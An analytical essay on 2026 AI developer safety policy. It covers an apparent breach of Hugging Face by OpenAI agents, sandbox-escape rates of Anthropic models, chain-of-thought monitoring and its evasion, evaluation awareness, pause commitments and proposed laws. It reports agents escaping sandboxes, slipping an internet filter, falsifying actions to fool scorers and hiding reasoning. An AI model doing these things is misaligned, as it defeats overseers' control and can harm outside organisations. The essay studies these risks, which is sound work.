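Sceptics see less need to explain the agents' motives. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and evidence of suspicious behaviour that the company missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes a similar point. On this view, the intrusion might never have happened if OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, or if the team that saw the messages in May had made their importance clear to the people who handled the July outage. Companies have made such mistakes for decades when dealing with human intruders and ordinary malware.

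OpenAI's findings support some of this criticism. Its technical report says the protections it uses on released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. METR also thinks the filters OpenAI had turned off would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it didn't investigate this.

OpenAI nevertheless concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). The strongest argument for this is that OpenAI fixed the weakness it knew about in early July, but agents found another way out within about a day of the tests restarting. An ordinary program wouldn't have searched for one, even in a badly sealed environment. OpenAI had also given the agents resources that a human intruder would struggle to obtain, including a place inside its network and enough computing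 power for tens of thousands of them to work at once.

In the earlier formula, better security raises d, the chance of stopping a harmful action, while better alignment lowers p, the chance that an agent attempts one. The sceptics are probably right that better security would have prevented the July attack. But a company that plans to run far more agents can't rely on security alone. If use grows a hundredfold and the rate of attempts stays the same, safeguards that used to stop 99% of attempts would have to stop 99.99% to keep the number of harmful actions the same.

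### Reading the chain of thought

A developer can read a model's chain of thought, or have another model read it, and look for a plan to cheat before the agent carries it out. This safeguard has no close equivalent in ordinary security, and it is much easier than interpreting the billions of numbers inside the model. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning itself. If a developer penalised suspicious thoughts, the model might learn to leave them out of the text and still act on them.

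In July the agents' reasoning was more reliable than the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts METR studied, agents had falsified actions, apparently in small tests of ways to fool the scorer. The agents showed little interest in disguising their thoughts, and one speculated that nobody was recording them. They also rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Investigators could therefore learn a lot from the reasoning about why the agents acted as they did.

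OpenAI, however, did not use this information in time. When it later ran automated monitors over the earlier training run, they showed that forbidden communication had been increasing. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so this result doesn't show how well they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

The amount of text is a problem too. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Routine monitoring should cost much less because its questions are narrower, but a developer may have to monitor tens of thousands of agents at once. METR's researchers also found the text difficult to understand, and in places they could not tell what it meant.

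METR had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose work it was reviewing, and once did not make clear that an agent had described a malicious change as something harmless. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them.

In its framework for the new laws, OpenAI expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become a weaker safeguard. It describes Tier 2 models as able, among other things, to evade this monitoring, and at Tier 3 the monitoring can no longer rule out that a model is escaping human control. The safeguard would then be least reliable for the most dangerous models. Business Standard also reports that, according to unnamed sources, some internal models already hide their reasoning, but the sources don't say how often this happens.

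OpenAI is still putting much more computing power into chain-of-thought monitoring. That makes sense while models reason openly, since the July transcripts contained many warnings a monitor could catch. If models get better at hiding their plans, a suspicious passage will still be useful evidence, but a transcript without one will be increasingly weak evidence that the model has nothing to hide.

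### Anthropic's changing ratings

Anthropic publishes an overall judgement of misalignment risk alongside its strongest models. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It said recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Its earlier tests of the models had not changed its view in this way.

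The rating for Mythos 5.2 in November was again "low", although results on one important test had improved greatly. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible to complete without leaving it. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%. These scenarios resemble the situation that led to the July attack, where an agent could either accept failure or break the rules.

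The improvement is less reassuring because Mythos 5.2 is also more likely to suspect that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a separate set of audits in which Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion inside its models. The signs were linked to an actual choice by the model in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

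A rough calculation suggests that suspicion of being tested doesn't fully explain Mythos 5.2's better sandbox results. If the models never left the sandbox when they suspected a test, and suspected one as often there as in the audits, then Mythos 5.1 left in about 32% of the scenarios it took to be real and Mythos 5.2 in about 5%. But a strange, weakened sandbox may arouse much more suspicion than the average audit. If Mythos 5.2 recognised 90% of the scenarios as tests, its overall rate of 3.1% would mean that it left the sandbox in 31% of the others, about as often as Mythos 5.1 in the first calculation.

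cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often the suspicion occurs but says little or nothing about whether it makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic acknowledges that it makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In his review of the November system card, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is still low, but says such ratings ultimately come down to the company's judgement. Anthropic could put that judgement on firmer ground by weakening the internal signs of suspicion and checking whether the model leaves the sandbox more often.

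## How the scenarios change development and release

Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 as "low" and released the model. Such a rating affects what a company does only if a higher risk rating would have made the company stop. In its policy between 2023 and early 2026, Anthropic explicitly promised to stop.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's September 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL), modeled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. An ASL-2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but not reliably, and in no more detail than an internet search. An ASL-3 model could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make one. Each level required stronger safeguards than the last, and Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. Amodei hoped this would push competitors to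 make similar promises and eventually inspire binding rules, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*.

The policy came under commercial pressure in February 2025, when safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing releases, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that he postponed the launch anyway, a decision he called painful. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Three months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, the first model to trigger them.

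By then Anthropic had already dropped another promise. In 2023 it had said it would define ASL-4, including the warning signs to test for, before it trained an ASL-3 model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that when Opus 4 came out, the policy had general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no detailed tests for warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

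Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's main reason was that a careful developer who stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace. It was also finding its thresholds hard to apply. Two weeks earlier, it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This difficulty is a fair argument against an automatic pause, since nobody may be able to tell when it should take effect.

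Competition is a weaker reason for changing course, because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would require a large sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped its promise just as the models were nearing a level at which keeping it might have required one.

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) offered a defence in advance, comparing such commitments to a rough first version of a product, which a company tries out, finds fault with and improves. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually settle the open questions. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, which does well on frequency, with eight versions of its policy by the end of May 2026, half of them published that year. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. In April, for instance,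 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But Karnofsky's defence works better for a company that has learned its rule was badly designed than for one that has found its rivals won't follow the rule.

In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for its safety work. By April it had met two of those goals by starting a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on whether changing how it keeps data would improve its safeguards. A company can meet goals like these without holding back any model. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can, but the 2023 policy had required it to pause.

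Outsiders have gained information in exchange. METR was able to dispute Anthropic's reasoning about automated research because the company had published it.

### What the companies have held back

The decisions of autumn 2026 run from minor restrictions on a product to limits on research itself.

| Decision | Main scenario behind it | What the company held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking abilities (September) | Cyberattack by customers | Some features, for most customers |
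| Anthropic admits outside evaluators (October) | Misalignment and automated research | Nothing, but outsiders see more |
| OpenAI pauses training (August and September) | Misaligned agents | Training runs, for weeks |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Misaligned agents | One model's public release |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | Theft of the model, and misalignment | The start of training, for at least six weeks |
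| Anthropic adopts a waiting period (November) | Automated research | Use of a new model in capability research, for 14 days |

Restricting features costs a company least because it can still sell the model for everything else. When OpenAI released Astra, the ordinary version refused advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers had access to its full abilities. OpenAI later sold GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers. The restriction guards against customers who want to attack somebody, but it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were running inside OpenAI with some safeguards switched off.

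### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible. Anthropic took the first of these on its own, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, roughly what the company's own risk assessors have. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to the redactions as long as it doesn't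 reveal what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company considers the comparison imperfect. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which banks can't do. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that both companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

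Outsiders learned from METR's November assessment that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi credits the companies for letting evaluators in, but thinks the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality" because the companies also have intellectual property to protect. Evaluators who find a danger can report it but have no power to stop the model.

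### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

After the July attack, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer after finding break-ins by its own models.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman's November essay mentions the escape from the training sandbox.

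Days later OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers probably waited only a month or two longer for a stronger model. OpenAI may have fixed the problem quickly, which is what a company should do after shelving a model. Even so, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more a short delay to the product line than a decision to do without its abilities.

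OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no capability threshold for misalignment, so none of these stoppages came from crossing one. Misalignment was the scenario that the fewest frameworks covered in 2025, but it has since caused the longest stoppages, mainly because agents did something too serious to ignore.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic's measures of 30 November were different because no incident had forced them. The company moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to protect the finished model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't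 satisfied with progress by then. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though it released Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, many of them from the teams that train models, and is moving more than 100 others. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Moving so many people away from capability work may slow the company more than the new start date does.

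Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that the six-week delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. Research continues during the delay, so when the training run starts, it can use whatever the researchers have learned since November.

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this waiting period an experiment and wants a law that would set it at 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it.

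A simple calculation shows why he describes it as a speed limit. Suppose a company needs T days to build a successor once it can use its newest model, and has to wait W days before it may start. The number of generations in a year is then

G = 365 / (T + W)

| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 days | 5.2 a year | 4.3 a year | 2.3 a year |
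| 7 days | 52 a year | 17 a year | 3.8 a year |

At roughly today's pace, a two-week wait makes little difference. If AI shortened the work on each model generation to a week, the same wait would cut the number of generations by two thirds. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four a year, however fast the models worked. This calculation overstates the effect, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. A company could also avoid the rule by upgrading its models in steps too small to count as advancing the frontier.

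Lifland and his colleagues account for the continued research but assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. On that basis, a 14-day wait would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher by about two weeks, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These estimates are very uncertain and come from a group that expects very fast progress. They support Amodei's choice of method, but on these estimates the legal minimum he proposes would give researchers much less than the year or two he says they could use.

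### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI wants to limit how capable models become, regardless of how fast development moves. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Altman and Brockman would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

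The limits would rest partly on perplexity, or e^L, where L is the average of −log p and p is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, L is about 0.90 and the perplexity about 2.5, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. A better model might give 0.95, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, which lowers L to 0.63 and the perplexity to 1.9. Nearly two thirds of that improvement comes from the last token, to which the first model gave the lowest probability. OpenAI publishes L, the log-perplexity, and a limit at L = 0.70 would correspond to a perplexity of about 2.

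Perplexity has a large practical advantage over most capability tests because developers follow the loss throughout training and could stop as a model approached a limit. Many tests of hacking or biology, by contrast, need a finished model. Perplexity has also stayed useful as many benchmarks have become too easy.

Comparing models from different companies is harder because Pachocki's figures, as he says in a footnote, come from OpenAI's internal codebase, which other developers don't normally have. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same data. Mowshowitz quotes its score of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

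Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200, but one tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their log-perplexities would be 0.80 and 1.00, so a limit of 0.90 would stop one model and allow the other. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring bits per byte, which would give both models about 0.29. Everyone would still need a shared test text that nobody had trained on.

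A more serious problem is that a perplexity limit would allow a lot of progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. During that time its models learned to reason at length, and the time horizon METR measured rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about three hours for GPT-5. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's perplexity, they could have made most of that progress without breaking the agreement. Pachocki proposes limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and the limits may have to rely mostly on those other measurements.

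A limit would also give a company close to it a reason to make its model look worse than it is, whereas companies that compete on benchmarks want high scores. The company could report the score of an early version of the model, or choose test text that the model handles badly. An inspector would have to run the test on the actual model.

Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if one didn't. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, so a limit just above that range would follow from his argument, but he hasn't proposed one. Embedded evaluators could check compliance if companies gave them the base models. The hardest question is what would happen after a breach, because the main penalty in a voluntary agreement would be that the other companies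 crossed the limit too.

Anthropic would rather block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz complains that it hasn't named a concrete measure of its own. Lifland and his colleagues favour a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Computing power would be easier to count, but the cap would become less effective as research methods grew more efficient.

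### Scenarios that no threshold covers

Several of the dangers developers describe most vividly have not affected any release. Amodei worries more about a state or company seizing power with AI than about small groups misusing it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* opposes the concentration of power "among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Altman, in TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct*, contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold decentralised power. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what capabilities would lead it to withhold a model because of this concern.

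A capability threshold for this scenario would be hard to design, because the danger depends mostly on who the customer is and what laws constrain them. The same model that helps a ministry process tax returns could help it watch its opponents. Holding back a model could make things worse, since the company that built it would then be the only one using it. Rules about customers, contracts and the company's own leadership suit the problem better than capability tests, but the safety frameworks focus on tests.

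Mass job loss is different because the forecast is specific. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* recalls his 2025 warning that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The best evidence from 2026 points in the same direction but shows a much smaller change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their first study, a year earlier, had estimated a relative decline of 13%. They found no widespread displacement across the workforce. A gap between occupations doesn't alone show that AI is the cause, since employers of young programmers have also had other reasons to hire less.

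Even strong evidence of job losses would be hard to turn into a rule about releases. Employment figures arrive months late and reflect every company's models at once, so no developer could tell which release was responsible. Governments also have better remedies, such as taxes and benefits. Commercial incentives matter at least as much, because customers pay for a model that can do an analyst's job, whereas helping a customer build a weapon is a failure. The forecast did influence one decision inside Anthropic. In March 2025, Infobae reports, Amodei told staff that the company might slow its hiring to avoid layoffs when AI took over much of their technical work.

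Developers have the least reason to leave large-scale persuasion without a threshold, because researchers can measure it. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would stop assessing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, including in ways that might help swing an election (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Fourteen months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*).

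These results come from people who were already in a conversation. A propaganda campaign has to get people's attention first, and they may also hear from the other side, so the study doesn't show that a model could swing an election. But it does show that persuasive ability can be tested and has reached the level of human experts, which is roughly where developers set their thresholds for other dangers. Persuasion is therefore off OpenAI's list because of how the company defines severe harm.

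### Commitments under competition

Developers have carried out several short delays that they chose themselves. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022 for more safety testing, according to TIME, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Amodei told the magazine he suspected that waiting had been right, though it probably cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic also delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI stopped training in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Developers have been less reliable about commitments that would apply for as long as a danger lasted. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and its promise about ASL-4, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework as its models reached the old thresholds.

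Smaller rules have loosened too. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to several lapses, including finishing one round of tests three days late. It then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. Anthropic deserves credit for the admission, and the three-day delay did no harm, but the change shows that a company that writes its own rules can respond to missing a requirement by loosening it.

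The November delays don't yet prove that developers will stay cautious under competition, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Going public may also make it harder for a company to make firm promises. In its October prospectus, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Mowshowitz thinks securities law may prevent the company from publishing its perplexity scores until a quiet period ends on 14 December.

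Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China's, so six weeks is a real sacrifice for one company. No company could take the extra year or two he thinks safety research needs without losing its lead, so that time can only come from an agreement or a law.

The newer measures address internal deployment better than the 2023 release rules did. OpenAI's pauses stopped training and testing, and Anthropic's waiting period applies only inside the company. Anthropic's rule is narrow, however, because staff can use a new model immediately for work other than capability research, and a misaligned model could plant a flaw in that work too.

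### The White House accord and the law

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it. Its main contribution is breadth, because Meta and xAI joined the companies that were already asking for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the accord as support for embedded evaluators but wants a law that goes further.

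Developers already face some legal requirements. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their models' risks, test the models against deliberate attack and secure them. Business Standard points out that none of these laws limits how quickly models can improve themselves. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion, while the European Union can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

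A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks also has a weakness, because a company can put its more ambitious commitments in a separate voluntary document, where it can change them freely, and promise the state only what it is sure to deliver. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also has a separate document for the new laws.

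OpenAI also has a legal obligation that gets less attention, from commitments about safety and security decisions that state attorneys general obtained when it restructured its business. Its nonprofit kept full control over those decisions. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) argues that the commitments cover the choices behind the July attack, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume testing after a partial repair. The group campaigned against the restructuring, so it has an interest in reading the commitments broadly. If it is right, the nonprofit's board has to answer to the states for decisions that OpenAI otherwise treats as its own.

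Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. The law would set a minimum standard that states could exceed, and complying with it wouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. The power to block models would restore some of what Anthropic's policy lost in February, but rivals would have to stop too. Lifland and his colleagues support this power, though they expect disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle whether a model is safe. Anthropic gave much the same reason for no longer trusting its own thresholds, and a regulator would have to make those judgements knowing less about the model than the company does.
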